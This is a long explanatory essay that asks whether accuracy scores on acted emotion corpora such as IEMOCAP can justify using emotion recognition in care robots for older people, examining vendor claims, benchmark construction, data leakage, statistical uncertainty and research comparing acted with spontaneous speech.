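# Can accuracy on acted-emotion corpora such as IEMOCAP certify emotion recognition in care robots?

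## Care robots that infer feelings, and the argument from a test score

Affect recognition software infers a person's emotional state from signals such as voice, face or movement. Makers of companion and care robots now build it into machines for older people, so that a robot can comfort a resident who seems lonely or tell staff when someone seems low. Researchers have developed and tested much of this software on acted corpora, which are labelled sets of recordings of performers portraying emotions, either scripted or improvised. One of the most used is IEMOCAP, a University of Southern California collection of conversations between pairs of actors. A program that labels most of IEMOCAP's clips correctly has picked up something about how people sound and look. It is a separate question whether its score is good evidence that a robot can correctly infer the feelings of an 85-year-old in a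 care home. The question has practical importance because such robots are already in use.

### Robots in use and their accuracy claims

The Shulu Community Service Center in Hefei, in eastern China, has a robot that assesses the mental health of older people. According to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026), large AI models analyse facial expressions, eye features and small body movements from the robot's cameras, combine them with physiological signals and produce a report on the person's mental state. The article does not name the maker or give an accuracy figure. It also does not mention any comparison of the robot's reports with a clinician's assessment or with the older people's own accounts of how they felt.

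The Guangxi region in southern China bought 35 Fubao KZ100 companion robots and placed them in welfare homes and community care centres to give older people company and psychological support. The robot holds spoken conversations and is supposed to recognise anxiety and ease it. *机器人产业掘金“情绪经济”* (2026), a July article in 经济参考报 (Economic Information Daily), reports this but gives no accuracy figure for the Fubao and describes no test.

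The same article repeats a much more specific claim about UBTECH's lifelike U1 humanoids. At their launch, UBTECH (2026), a robot maker in Shenzhen, announced that their language model recognises more than 20 "fine-grained emotional states" with an accuracy above 90%. The company lists elder care among their uses. In the announcement, UBTECH did not specify the 20 states, who appeared in the test recordings, who judged each person's state, or how it calculated the percentage. Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *How large is China’s companion robot market?*, repeated the figure in August without citing a test, and Cheng, in *UBTech’s UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home*, traced it to Michael Tam, the company's chief brand officer. These articles therefore all repeat the seller's own claim. It is also unclear how many U1 robots work in care. UBTECH counted 13,361 orders by launch day,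 and Gasgoo's *UBTech Ultra-bionic Humanoid Robot Pre-orders Surpass 2,110 Units* gave mid-September as the latest date for first deliveries, but the order count does not show how many robots are in use in care settings.

A third figure comes from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, whose 1.2-metre robot Kangbao takes about 30 seconds to measure a person's heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, and also assigns one of 13 emotional states. According to Xinhua's *New companion robot brings emotion recognition to elderly care in China* (2026), its developers put the accuracy of the emotion recognition at more than 92% and credit repeated rounds of algorithm changes and "data validation". When Xinhua published the figure in April, trials with older people in local care facilities had yet to begin, so the figure did not come from those trials.

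Other robots are described without an accuracy figure. An'an, which looks like a panda cub, uses tone of voice and facial expression, and *‘Cyber panda’ to offer emotional support* (XJTLU, 2026) credits it with recognising that an older person's silence might stem from loneliness. Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University (XJTLU) co-developed the robot, and its team was planning early clinical trials with dementia patients in Australia. In *助行康复设备、陪聊机器人……高科技让养老生活更美好*, 殷, 李 and 施 (2026) reported that a Shanghai care home with more than 1,000 beds has piloted Fuzai, a furry companion with "AI emotion recognition", in some of its units for people with cognitive impairment. These residents may find it hard to correct a wrong inference.

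Cong Dachao, who directs home-robot strategy at the appliance maker Haier, told 经济参考报 that the core weaknesses of companion robots are memory, reasoning and the understanding of emotion. Cong's examples were mostly about memory, so the remark is weak evidence about emotion recognition, but it seems at odds with a 90% claim in the same article.

None of these sources mentions IEMOCAP or any other corpus, so UBTECH's and Kangbao's percentages may come from acted data or from something better or worse. Some research papers, however, explicitly cite results on an acted corpus as support for use in care. Jiang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A LLM-Based Robot Partner with Multi-modal Emotion Recognition*, built a service robot whose recogniser reached 74.15% accuracy on IEMOCAP, and concluded that the work "holds promise for applications in elder care". Li (2025), in *Improved Attention-Enhanced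 Efficient Face-Transformer Model for Multimodal Elderly Emotion Recognition*, tested a recogniser for older people at home on IEMOCAP and on Li's own dataset, reported precision of up to 94.37%, and judged the model suitable for monitoring emotion in smart homes. Researchers also use IEMOCAP to test recognisers built on large language models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AffectGPT MER-UniBench* includes a four-emotion version of it among seven public test sets for a 2025 model that takes in audio, video and text.

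### From signal to response

Li's model has conventional parts, which makes it a convenient example of how such software derives a label like "sadness" from a voice and a face.

The robot's software first cuts the microphone's air-pressure readings into short frames in which the sound is roughly steady. It also samples the camera's images and rescales them so that a dim room and a bright one yield comparable pixel values.

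The next step turns the signal into features, numbers that summarise what might matter for emotion. For sound, Li uses mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which compactly describe how the energy in each frame is spread across frequency bands spaced roughly as in human hearing. For the face, a neural network called EfficientFace converts each image into a list of numbers, which the software averages over the clip. A second network, a transformer, then weighs the sound and image features against each other and merges them. Jiang and colleagues add the words themselves as a third stream.

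Many newer systems do not use the hand-designed sound features. Their developers start with a pretrained model, a large network that has learned general patterns from large amounts of speech or video without emotion labels, and then train it further on a smaller set of labelled clips. A multimodal language model can also answer a written question about a recording, so its output may be a sentence instead of a single word. UBTECH's recogniser, named as Resonance-LM in Kyodo News PR Wire's *China's UBTECH unveils full-sized ultra-bionic humanoid robot U1 series*, appears to be of this kind.

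Then comes the label. In a conventional classifier like Li's, the merged features produce one score for each emotion on a fixed list, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score for emotion i, and the sum runs over every emotion on the list. If the scores are 2 for sadness, 1 for neutral and 0 for anger, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the output is "sadness". Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, the classifier divides all of the probability among the emotions on its list. A cough, a television in the background or an unlisted feeling therefore still gets one of those labels, unless the developers have added a way to abstain.

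The scores come from training, in which developers show the network thousands of clips labelled by people and adjust its internal weights until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. So the network learns whatever regularities connect these recordings to these labels. Depending on what the labels record, it learns to predict either the emotion an actor was told to portray or the emotion listeners reported hearing.

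The last step is the robot's response, where products differ most. At the 2025 World Robot Conference in Beijing, 刘 (2025) described companion robots that recognise an emotion and then choose the best match from a large set of preset reactions. An'an may play nostalgic music when a resident has sat listlessly for a long time. At a Shenzhen nursing home, Li and colleagues watched a small robot called Wukong listen to a woman's story from her youth, briefly summarise her feelings and offer a few words of comfort. UBTECH's U1 pairs a quick system, which responds within about half a second, with a slower one that, according to Cheng, helps track a user's emotions over a long relationship. The robot in Hefei produces a document about a person's mental state, so a wrong label can put an error about someone's mental health in that document, whereas a wrong label in An'an can lead to an unwanted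 song.

### Acted and spontaneous, felt and perceived

Researchers obtain emotional recordings in roughly three ways. In acted expression, a performer shows an emotion on instruction. In induced expression, an experimenter tries to bring about a real feeling, for instance with a sad film or a frustrating task, and records the response. Spontaneous expression arises in a person's life or in a real interaction, without instruction to show an emotion. The boundaries are not perfectly sharp, since a good actor may feel some of the emotion, and people also perform a little during family visits. IEMOCAP's creators call its improvised sessions, in which actors make up dialogue for a given scenario, "spontaneous", but these sessions belong with acted expression because the actors are still portraying emotions on request.

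Emotion labels can also differ in whether they refer to felt or perceived emotion. Felt emotion is the state the person is in, which researchers usually study through that person's own report. Perceived emotion is what observers attribute to the person. For example, a resident in pain might smile through her daughter's visit. Three observers watching the video would probably all write "happy", and a recogniser that output "happy" would be right about the perceived emotion and wrong about the felt one. Both kinds of label are legitimate, and self-reports can also be wrong, since people may not know what they feel or may not want to say. But the same recogniser can score differently on observers' labels than on self-reports, and readers cannot tell from a percentage alone which kind was used.

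Labels also come in two formats. A discrete label is one emotion word from a fixed list, such as anger or sadness. A dimensional rating places the expression on scales, most often valence (from negative to positive), activation (from calm to excited) and dominance (from weak to strong). Quiet grief and fury might both get low valence, but fury would get higher activation. The vendors' claims about 13 or "more than 20" states all refer to discrete labels.

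### What an accuracy figure counts

Since a label is someone's judgement, it helps to know how much the raters agreed. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters beyond what chance would produce. If P is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over clips, and C is the share that would agree by chance, kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If P is 60% and C is 40%, kappa is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33.

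Measuring the recogniser's performance starts with a confusion matrix, a table that compares the dataset's labels with the software's outputs. The invented example below has 100 clips and two labels.

| | Output "neutral" | Output "sad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled neutral | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| Labelled sad | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The software matches the label on 87 + 4 = 91 of the 100 clips, so its weighted accuracy, as speech emotion researchers call this share, is 91%. However, the bottom row shows that it misses six of the ten sad clips. Unweighted accuracy gives these errors more weight by averaging the share correct within each class. The software is right on 96.7% of the neutral clips and 40% of the sad ones, so its unweighted accuracy is 68.3%. A program that always output "neutral" would have a weighted accuracy of 90% and an unweighted accuracy of 50%.

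Two further measures take account of false alarms. The positive predictive value is the share of a system's alarms that are correct. If "sad" triggers a message to staff, the software sends seven messages and four are right, which gives 57%. This share would fall if sadness were rarer and the software otherwise behaved the same. The F1 score of a class combines the share of that class that the software found with the share of its predictions for that class that were right:

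F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The F1 score is 8 / 17, or 0.47, for "sad" and 174 / 183, or 0.95, for "neutral". Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, here 0.71. The same table therefore gives 91%, 68%, 57% and 0.71, all correctly calculated. Without the class sizes and the name of the measure, nobody can tell whether "over 90%" is like the best of these cases or like the program that always outputs "neutral". For dimensional ratings, where an answer can be nearly right, researchers report a correlation between the software's ratings and the human ones.

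How to interpret the score also depends on which recordings the developers held back for the test. In a speaker-independent test, the software labels recordings of people whose voices were absent from its training data. Otherwise, a good score may partly reflect familiarity with particular voices. In a cross-corpus test, the developers train on one set of recordings and test on another, which changes the microphones, speakers, situations and often the raters all at once.

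### From score to certificate in seven premises

Psychologists and educational testers have long worried about the gap between a score and what people conclude from it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Samuel Messick, whose 1989 account became the standard one, held that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. A vocabulary test may be a fair measure of a schoolchild's reading but a poor measure of a new immigrant's intelligence. Michael Kane turned this into a working method, in which whoever proposes to use a score builds a validity argument. They write out the chain of inferences from the observed performance to the final decision, state the assumption behind each inference, and look for evidence on the weakest ones. Care robots need this method twice, because corpus accuracy is used to judge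 the recogniser, and the recogniser's output is then used to judge what a resident feels.

In short, the argument from a test score is that the software did well on IEMOCAP, so people may rely on what a robot running it infers about residents. A certificate, in the ordinary sense, is someone's formal assurance of that conclusion, though the law attaches its own procedures to the word. The argument needs at least seven premises when written out in Kane's manner.

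1. **The score is a stable measure of performance on the corpus.** Another competent team, testing the same software on the same recordings, would get about the same number. The figure does not hang on which clips they kept, how they split the speakers or which kind of accuracy they reported.
2. **Acted expression resembles spontaneous expression.** The cues that give away an actor's sadness are, near enough, the ones present when a person is sad without having been asked to be.
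3. **The labels name states that people express distinguishably.** There is something in voices, faces and movements that separates "sad" from "frustrated" or "neutral", and the list does not cut across what people really express or leave out most of it.
4. **Observers' labels match what the speaker feels.** When raters agree that a speaker is angry, the speaker usually is.
5. **Performance carries over to new recordings.** The software works about as well with other microphones, rooms, speakers and topics as it did within the corpus.
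6. **Performance carries over to people in care.** It also works for residents who are much older than the actors, and who may be ill, medicated, hard of hearing or living with dementia.
7. **That accuracy is enough for what the robot does.** The errors that remain are few enough, and mild enough in their effects, for the particular response the robot makes.

Premises 2 and 5 are different claims, because 2 is about people and 5 is about software. Actors might express emotion as other people do, while a recogniser still fails on new recordings because it relied on the acoustics of one studio. Most of the premises are also matters of degree. Acted anger could closely resemble real anger while acted sadness does not resemble real sadness, in which case the argument would work for anger but not for sadness.

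For any given use, the argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, and a near-perfect benchmark score does not support a weak premise about residents. If the argument fails, its conclusion may still be true. A robot could be right about residents' feelings for reasons the benchmark does not measure, but its maker would need other evidence to show that.

How much the argument relies on each premise depends on what the maker claims and what the robot does. A company that claimed only that its robot detects when a voice would sound sad to most listeners could drop premise 4. A company that tested its robot on a representative group of residents, against their own accounts of how they felt, would not need to reason from actors and could replace premises 2, 5 and 6 with a measurement. Wukong's summary of a story relies little on premise 7, because the woman who told the story is there and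 can correct the robot. The Hefei robot's report relies heavily on premises 4 and 7, because it describes the person's mental state and a member of staff may read it when that person is no longer in the room.

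## What an IEMOCAP score measures

The first of the seven premises requires an IEMOCAP score to be stable. Its stability depends partly on how the corpus was recorded and labelled, and partly on choices that were left open and that later researchers have made differently.

### Recording the actors

Many earlier collections of emotional speech consisted of actors reading isolated sentences in a named emotion. In *IEMOCAP*, Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) wanted something closer to conversation. They auditioned performers, chose seven professional actors and three senior drama students, and recorded them in five sessions, each pairing one woman with one man.

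Every pair performed the same three short plays, which the researchers had picked from more than 100. An experienced theatre professional supervised the rehearsals and steered the actors away from exaggeration. The pairs also improvised eight scenarios, with a target emotion for each actor. In one, a traveller learns that the airline has lost a bag worth over $150 and will pay only $50. The traveller is furious, while an airline employee stays neutral and tries to calm the traveller. In another, someone grieves for a close friend who has died of cancer.

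The actors sat about three metres apart, with a directional microphone pointed at each. One wore 53 small markers on the face so that cameras could track its movements. The other actor then wore the markers, and the pair recorded everything again. The researchers cut the resulting material, about 12 hours, into 10,039 turns, of which 5,255 were scripted and 4,784 improvised. A turn is a stretch in which one actor is speaking and lasts 4.5 seconds on average.

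USC SAIL's own web page, *The Interactive Emotional Dyadic Motion Capture (IEMOCAP) Database*, describes the corpus as "acted", but some later users overlook this. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a paper on audio models, uses IEMOCAP as a "non-acted" benchmark to check whether a result holds outside acted emotion. IEMOCAP can't show that, because its speakers were acting too.

### What the labels record

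Busso and colleagues had six students, all fluent in English, judge the emotion in the recordings, with three assessing each turn. They did this instead of simply labelling each turn with the emotion they had asked for, because an actor can fail to convey that emotion and a viewer can see a different one. The students watched the videos in order, so they had the actor's face, voice and words as well as the preceding conversation. Many recognisers tested on IEMOCAP get only the sound, or the sound and a transcript.

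For each turn, a student could choose one or more of nine options (anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear, surprise, frustration, excitement and neutral) or write in something else. The option with the most votes became the label, and tied turns got no label. Researchers usually call this a majority vote, although the winning option can have less than half the votes when a student ticks more than one.

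The vote produced a label for 74.6% of all turns, 83.1% of improvised turns and 66.9% of scripted ones. Busso and colleagues attributed the lower share for scripted turns to the plays, whose characters move gradually from one emotion to another. Fleiss' kappa was 0.27 over all turns and 0.40 over labelled turns, where it was higher partly because ties were excluded. Merging happiness with excitement and pooling the rare emotions raised kappa to 0.35 over all turns and 0.48 over labelled turns.

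Busso and colleagues described this as fair to moderate agreement, in line with similar corpora. That seems right to me, since people read emotions differently, but it limits what a test score can mean. Many labels rest on two votes out of three, and three other students would presumably have labelled some turns differently. A program that matches an IEMOCAP label has matched what a few students perceived. When six of the actors later rated their own improvised turns, they often disagreed with the students.

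### From 10,039 turns to 5,531

Researchers rarely test on the whole corpus. In *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*, Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023) reviewed published uses of it and found that the most common version has four classes: neutral, sad, angry and happy, with excitement counted as happiness. The steps below lead from the recordings to this benchmark. The middle two figures are estimates from the published percentages.

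| Step | Turns left |
|---|---|
| All recorded turns | 10,039 |
| Keep turns whose vote produced a label | about 7,490 |
| Remove frustration | about 5,650 |
| Remove surprise, fear, disgust and "other" | 5,531 |

The final set has 1,708 neutral, 1,636 happy, 1,103 angry and 1,084 sad turns. Together they last about seven hours and make up 55% of the turns the actors recorded. A program that always answered "neutral" would get 31% weighted accuracy and 25% unweighted accuracy.

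Both of the large removals make the test easier. The turns without a label are the ones on which the students split, so they are likely to include much of the ambiguous material. Chou (2024), in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, argues that leaving them out produces a simpler test set that only partly represents how well a system works. Chou also found that dropping ties and ignoring the dissenting votes on the remaining turns discards 25.3% of the turns but 45.7% of the individual ratings. Requiring more than half of the votes for a label raises these losses to 31.4% and 49.4%.

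Frustration is different because the students usually recognised it. It accounts for about a quarter of the labelled turns, and Busso and colleagues included it because they considered it important for applications. It was also the emotion the students most often confused with anger and neutral, two of the classes that researchers keep. It received 17% of their votes on turns labelled angry and 13% on turns labelled neutral. When researchers drop frustration, software no longer has to distinguish it from either class, which a care robot would have to do constantly. If a resident is frustrated because she can't get her hearing aid to work, a recogniser with the four usual labels has to call her neutral, sad, angry or happy.

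The reduced list also complicates comparisons with people. The students' individual votes matched the final label about 72% of the time, and recent software scores above 75%, but the students chose among ten options and the software chooses among four. If we count only the students' votes that fell within the four benchmark classes, the same data imply a match of roughly 90%. Both human figures are inflated because each student's own vote helped decide the label, but they don't support the claim that software now recognizes these actors' emotions better than people do.

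Wu, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *EMO-SUPERB*, kept all 10,039 turns and all the original emotions, and allowed a turn to have more than one correct emotion. The best pretrained speech model they tested had a macro-F1 of 0.34. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *From Generative to Discriminative*, tested a similar kind of model, Whisper-large, on the four-class set and got 0.70. The two tests also differ in other ways, including how they count a correct answer, so the turns and emotions left out of the four-class set may not explain the whole gap. Still, "70% on IEMOCAP" refers to the easier, four-class task.

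### Who is in the training set

IEMOCAP has no official test set, so each team decides which turns to train on and which to hold back. That choice can change the score more than a new model does.

The simplest way to split IEMOCAP for testing is to shuffle all the turns and hold back a random fifth, which puts every actor's voice in both the training and test sets. For a speaker-independent test, researchers hold back either one session at a time, which keeps both of its actors out of training, or one actor at a time. They repeat this until every actor has been in the test set, then average the scores.

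Four models in Antoniou and colleagues' review had published scores under both kinds of test:

| Model | Voices shared with training | Voices held back |
|---|---|---|
| Gat and colleagues, HuBERT | 81.0% | 74.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, HuBERT | 79.6% | 73.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, wav2vec 2.0 | 77.5% | 71.0% |
| Feng and colleagues | 75.5% | 68.6% |

These are weighted accuracies, and each model loses 6.5 to 6.9 points in the speaker-independent test. The true loss may be slightly larger, because three of the four models had more training data per round in that test. On other acted corpora, *Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) measured losses of 6.9 to 63.1 points.

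Teams also chose different classes and different parts of the corpus. Some tested only on improvised turns, which are easier. Zhu and Li's model scored 81.2% on improvised turns and 71.4% on scripted ones. Other teams left out the turns labelled happy but kept those labelled excited. Zhu and Li also did this, and used a random split, for the 73.7% they reported on improvised and scripted turns combined. Antoniou and colleagues got nearly the same result when they repeated the original procedure. When they retrained the model with the happy turns included and tested it on speakers held out of training, it scored 63.8%.

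They present this fall of almost ten points as evidence of how much the choice of classes matters. I'm not sure it is, since the new procedure also separated the speakers, and that change alone lowered the scores of the four models above by nearly seven points. The case does show that a result can be perfectly repeatable and still depend heavily on choices that a reader would not notice in the headline figure.

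Antoniou and colleagues recommended a common procedure that uses the 5,531 turns and holds back one actor at a time. They then tried to rerun nine published models with public code and succeeded with five. Most of the other failures came from code that would not run. Wu and colleagues cite this study for the claim that 80.77% of papers in the field have results that cannot be reproduced. That figure seems to count as failures all of the review's 26 results except the five successes, including many that nobody had tried to rerun because the code was not public. Outsiders could not check most of these results, but that does not mean the results were wrong.

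### Leaks that remain

Holding back one actor at a time can still leak that actor's voice into the training data. The two actors in a session interrupt each other and talk at once, so the partner's turns can also contain the test actor's voice. For this reason, Wu and colleagues put both members of a pair on the same side of the train-test split. They say that studies with leaky splits score about 4% higher, but this figure compares different studies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of overlapping speech. The procedure that Antoniou and colleagues recommended doesn't rule out this leak, because the test speaker's partner can be among the eight actors in the training set.

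The scripts may be another leak, and holding back a whole session doesn't prevent it. All five pairs performed the same three plays, so a system trained on four pairs has already been trained on most of the fifth pair's scripted lines, with the emotions students perceived in them. This matters most for systems that use words as well as sound, as most of the top ones now do. In Watawana and colleagues' experiments, adding an automatic transcript raised macro-F1 from 72.8% to 75.8%. Some of that gain surely reflects real information in what people say, since a language model given only the transcripts, with no training on IEMOCAP, reached 54.2%. I don't know how much of the rest comes from memorized lines. Testing on improvised turns alone would help to find out.

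Watawana and colleagues also looked at which words their trained system associated with each emotion. On IEMOCAP, the words nearest to "sad" included "aging" and "elder". They stress that these are associations and may not influence the system's answers. A developer putting such a system into a robot for older people would still have good reason to check whether they do, and the IEMOCAP score would not show this.

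Researchers do not always use the same names for the measures. The thesis *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) defines unweighted accuracy as the share of all clips classified correctly, which most of the field calls weighted accuracy. The choice of definition makes little difference on the four-class set because the classes are fairly similar in size.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

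In *Emotion as a Distribution*, Lin, Yang and Chen (2026) compiled recent four-class results, along with each paper's own description of its split. Weighted accuracy was about 78–80% on random splits, and unweighted accuracy was about 70–75% when a whole session was held back for testing. The table below combines the strongest results in their compilation with those of Watawana and colleagues.

| System | Input | What the test held back | Unweighted accuracy |
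|---|---|---|---|
| SDMMKD | sound and words | one actor at a time | 80.7% |
| Watawana and colleagues | sound, words, previous turn | one session at a time | 77.5% |
| EmoBridge | sound and words | speakers, in five rounds | 76.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | sound and words | one session at a time | 76.6% |
| TF-Mamba | sound | one fifth at a time, speakers not mentioned | 75.7% |

Watawana and colleagues say the strongest result comparable to their own is 77.6%, from a 2025 system by Chen and colleagues. So the best systems match the students' votes roughly 76–81% of the time when classifying four emotions in speakers whose voices they were not trained on.

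Accuracy on IEMOCAP has risen slowly. Antoniou and colleagues confirmed a weighted accuracy of 78.2% for a model that Cai and colleagues published in 2021, holding out one actor at a time. SDMMKD reaches 79.7% under the same kind of split. Speech models improved enormously in those years, so I suspect the labels are now part of what limits accuracy. If another group of students would have voted differently on some turns, even an excellent recogniser will be marked wrong on them.

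The 74.15% that Jiang and colleagues reported for their service robot is an ordinary IEMOCAP score compared with those in the table. Li reported precision of up to 94.37%, about 14 points above the best accuracy in the table. Precision is a different measure from accuracy, and Li also used a second dataset, so the figure may be correct, but a difference in the test is a likelier explanation for the gap than a much better model. A difference in the test is also the likelier explanation for UBTECH's claim of more than 90% on over 20 emotions, since no model in the table comes close to 90% on four.

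### Models that may have heard the test

The newest recognisers, language models that take audio input, create a further difficulty because they learn from huge collections of recordings. Watawana and colleagues found that Audio Flamingo 3 reached a macro-F1 of 76.7% on IEMOCAP without fine-tuning on the corpus, almost equalling their own trained system. This would be impressive evidence of a general ability if the model's training data had not included IEMOCAP.

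But "without fine-tuning" only means that Watawana and colleagues did not train the model on IEMOCAP. Its developers may have done so earlier. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* lists IEMOCAP among several corpora that are widely used as training data and also used to test audio models. This does not establish that any particular model has trained on the test turns, but a company that cites an audio model's IEMOCAP score should be able to say whether IEMOCAP was in the training data. Without an answer, I would give the score little weight.

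A milder form of exposure affects everyone, because researchers try many designs, test them on the same ten actors and publish the ones that do well. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they reused the same five test sessions across their comparisons, as is normal in benchmark studies. Over 18 years, this may have favoured designs that happen to suit these ten voices.

### How much ten speakers can tell us

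If a team avoids all these problems and gets 77%, how close is that to the score the software would get with other speakers of the same kind?

IEMOCAP has 5,531 turns but only ten actors, and for estimating how software would do with new people, the effective sample size is much closer to ten. Turns from the same actor are not independent. If the software does poorly on one woman's voice, it will probably make mistakes on hundreds of her turns. The usual 95% interval, about plus or minus 1.1 points, treats every turn as an independent test and is therefore too narrow for this purpose.

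Suppose, purely as an illustration, that accuracy varies from actor to actor with a standard deviation of 6 points. The 95% interval around the average of ten actors is then

± t × s / √n = 2.262 × 6 / √10 ≈ 4.3 points

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of actors and t is the multiplier for a sample of ten. A score of 77% would be compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 73% to 81%, which covers almost every system in the table above.

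Published results suggest that 6 points is somewhat high but not unreasonable. *Improving Speech Emotion Recognition with Mutual Information Regularized Generative Model* (Ahn, Rana and colleagues, 2025) reports the average and standard deviation of scores from tests that held out one actor at a time. The basic model had an unweighted accuracy of 60.8% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, which gives an interval of about plus or minus 3.5 points. With artificial training data added, the accuracy was 63.4% and the standard deviation 2.5 points, which gives an interval of plus or minus 1.8 points. The spread therefore depends on the model as well as on the actors.

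Watawana and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 3.5 points across the five sessions for their 77.5% result, and attributed variation of this size to some pairs of speakers being harder than others. With five sessions the multiplier is larger, 2.776, and the interval is again about plus or minus 4.3 points. All of these intervals are rough, because the rounds of a rotating test share most of their training data, so their results are not fully independent, and because the calculation treats the actors as a random sample of some larger group of speakers.

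Comparing two systems on the same actors is easier than estimating how well either would do with new people, because a difficult voice tends to lower both scores. But having only five sessions still limits the comparison. Lin and colleagues point out that if one system beats another in all five, a test based only on swapping the signs of the differences has 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns, so its two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. That is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, however large the difference. Other tests can reach the threshold, but they need stronger assumptions. Lin and colleagues also found that rerunning their main system changed its score by about one point, so a one-point gap is little evidence of which system is better.

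Recording more turns from the same ten people would barely help with any of this. With a standard deviation of 6, researchers would need about 37 speakers to narrow the interval to plus or minus 2 points.

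## How acted and spontaneous expression differ

Even a stable IEMOCAP score measures only how well software labels the emotions of ten actors. Whether it applies to other people depends on the second premise, that an actor's sadness has nearly the same cues as spontaneous sadness. Researchers have tested this premise with human listeners and by analyzing the recordings themselves. The tests address three separate questions: whether listeners can tell acted from spontaneous expression, whether the two differ acoustically, and whether the differences between emotions, such as anger and sadness, take the same form in both.

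A recogniser labels speech mainly by how emotions differ from one another. Software trained on actors could therefore still tell an angry voice from a sad one if actors spoke a little more clearly than other people in every emotion. But it would learn the wrong cue for anger if actors got louder when angry while other people spoke faster.

### Real interviews and their re-enactments

A fair comparison of acted and spontaneous speech needs the same words spoken both ways. For *Authentic and play-acted vocal emotion expressions reveal acoustic differences*, Jürgens, Hammerschmidt and Fischer (2011) chose interviews from a German radio archive in which people sounded angry, afraid, sad or joyful, such as parents speaking about the death of a child. They cut out 80 fragments by 78 speakers, which lasted just under two seconds on average and contained no emotional keywords. Then 42 actors, mostly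 professionals, each received one or more of the transcripts, with a description of the situation and the emotion. They performed a longer passage containing the fragment, without knowing which words the researchers would use. Some recorded outdoors, so that a quiet background would not reveal that they were acting.

In *Encoding Conditions Affect Recognition of Vocally Expressed Emotions Across Cultures*, Jürgens, Drolet and colleagues (2013) played these clips to 120 listeners, 40 each in Germany, Romania and Indonesia. The listeners correctly identified clips as real or acted 58.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The Germans scored 62%, while the Romanians and Indonesians, who spoke no German, scored about 57%.

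Listeners may have been reacting to trained voices rather than to acting itself. To test this, Jürgens, Grass and colleagues (2015) added re-enactments by 39 people without professional training (*Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice*). They report 228 listeners, but their breakdowns by sex, occupation and age each add up to 128, which also fits their statement that 32 people rated each clip.

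These listeners were right 59.8% of the time, close to the earlier result. But two thirds of the clips were now acted, so a listener who answered "acted" every time would have scored 67%. Unweighted accuracy, the average in the last column below, corrects for this imbalance.

| Comparison | Real clips judged real | Acted clips judged acted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio and actors, three countries | 67.8% | 49.6% | 58.7% |
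| Radio and actors, 2015 | 72.7% | 57.5% | 65.1% |
| Radio and non-actors, 2015 | 72.7% | 49.1% | 60.9% |

Listeners tend to assume that speech is genuine, and they judged about half of the untrained speakers' re-enactments to be genuine. Longer clips would presumably have helped them tell the difference. All three studies use the same 80 radio fragments, so they are closer to one body of evidence than to three independent ones.

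### Acted anger and real sadness

Acting affected how well listeners in the three countries recognised emotions, even when they failed to identify it as acting. Asked which of the four emotions each clip expressed, they were right 41% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of recognising anger were about 3.9 times as high when an actor had performed it, while the odds of recognising sadness were about 1.8 times as high for the radio clips. Acting made no reliable difference for fear or joy.

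Listeners in every country were biased towards calling acted clips angry, which explains part of the advantage for acted anger because it produces more correct answers on the angry clips. In the 2015 study, Jürgens and colleagues used a measure that penalises listeners for overusing an answer. On this measure, professional actors' anger was still easier to recognise than real anger, and real sadness was still easier to recognise than acted sadness. Real joy also became easier to recognise than the professionals' joy. But the untrained speakers' anger was not reliably easier to recognise than real anger, so stage training may partly explain the professionals' advantage.

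These opposite effects nearly cancel out in the total. Listeners named the right emotion for 46% of the radio clips, 45% of the actors' clips and 43% of the untrained speakers' clips. These similar scores are hard to reconcile with the common complaint that actors produce caricatures, which should be easier to recognise. Averaging over emotions also hides a difference between the real and acted clips of sadness, which matters for a care robot meant to notice low mood.

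### What changes in the sound

The clearest acoustic difference is in how much pitch varies. In the 2015 study, the standard deviation of pitch was about 23 Hz in the radio clips, 31 Hz when actors spoke the same words and 33 Hz when untrained speakers did. The professional actors also had a different voice quality, with more energy in the low frequencies and a broader first formant, one of the resonances that give a vowel its character. The untrained speakers' first formant resembled that of the radio speakers, so this difference probably comes from voice training.

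In 2011, Jürgens and colleagues found that acted speech was neither higher in pitch nor faster than spontaneous speech. They had expected both differences because they thought actors would sound more aroused. They concluded that acting changes the voice in a general way, without necessarily exaggerating the emotion.

A livelier melody could still make some emotions easier to recognise and others harder. Varied pitch usually goes with aroused states such as anger, and flat pitch with sadness. If acting makes all speech more melodic, acted anger will sound angrier and acted sadness less sad, as the listeners' answers suggest. Jürgens and colleagues propose this explanation but did not test it directly. Some of the pitch variation may also come from reading aloud, because they had not asked the speakers to learn their lines. IEMOCAP's actors memorised their plays and improvised the rest, so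 their speech may have less of this variation.

Neither acoustic analysis of the radio clips found that acting changed the cues of one emotion differently from those of another, but this is limited evidence that each emotion keeps its own pattern. The 2011 analysis used vowels lasting about 0.08 seconds and found no acoustic difference between the emotions in those vowels, so it cannot establish that actors distinguish anger from sadness in the usual way. Jürgens and colleagues say they could not rule out that acting affects some emotions differently from others. The 2015 analysis carries more weight because it did find a higher pitch in anger, though it covers only a handful of cues.

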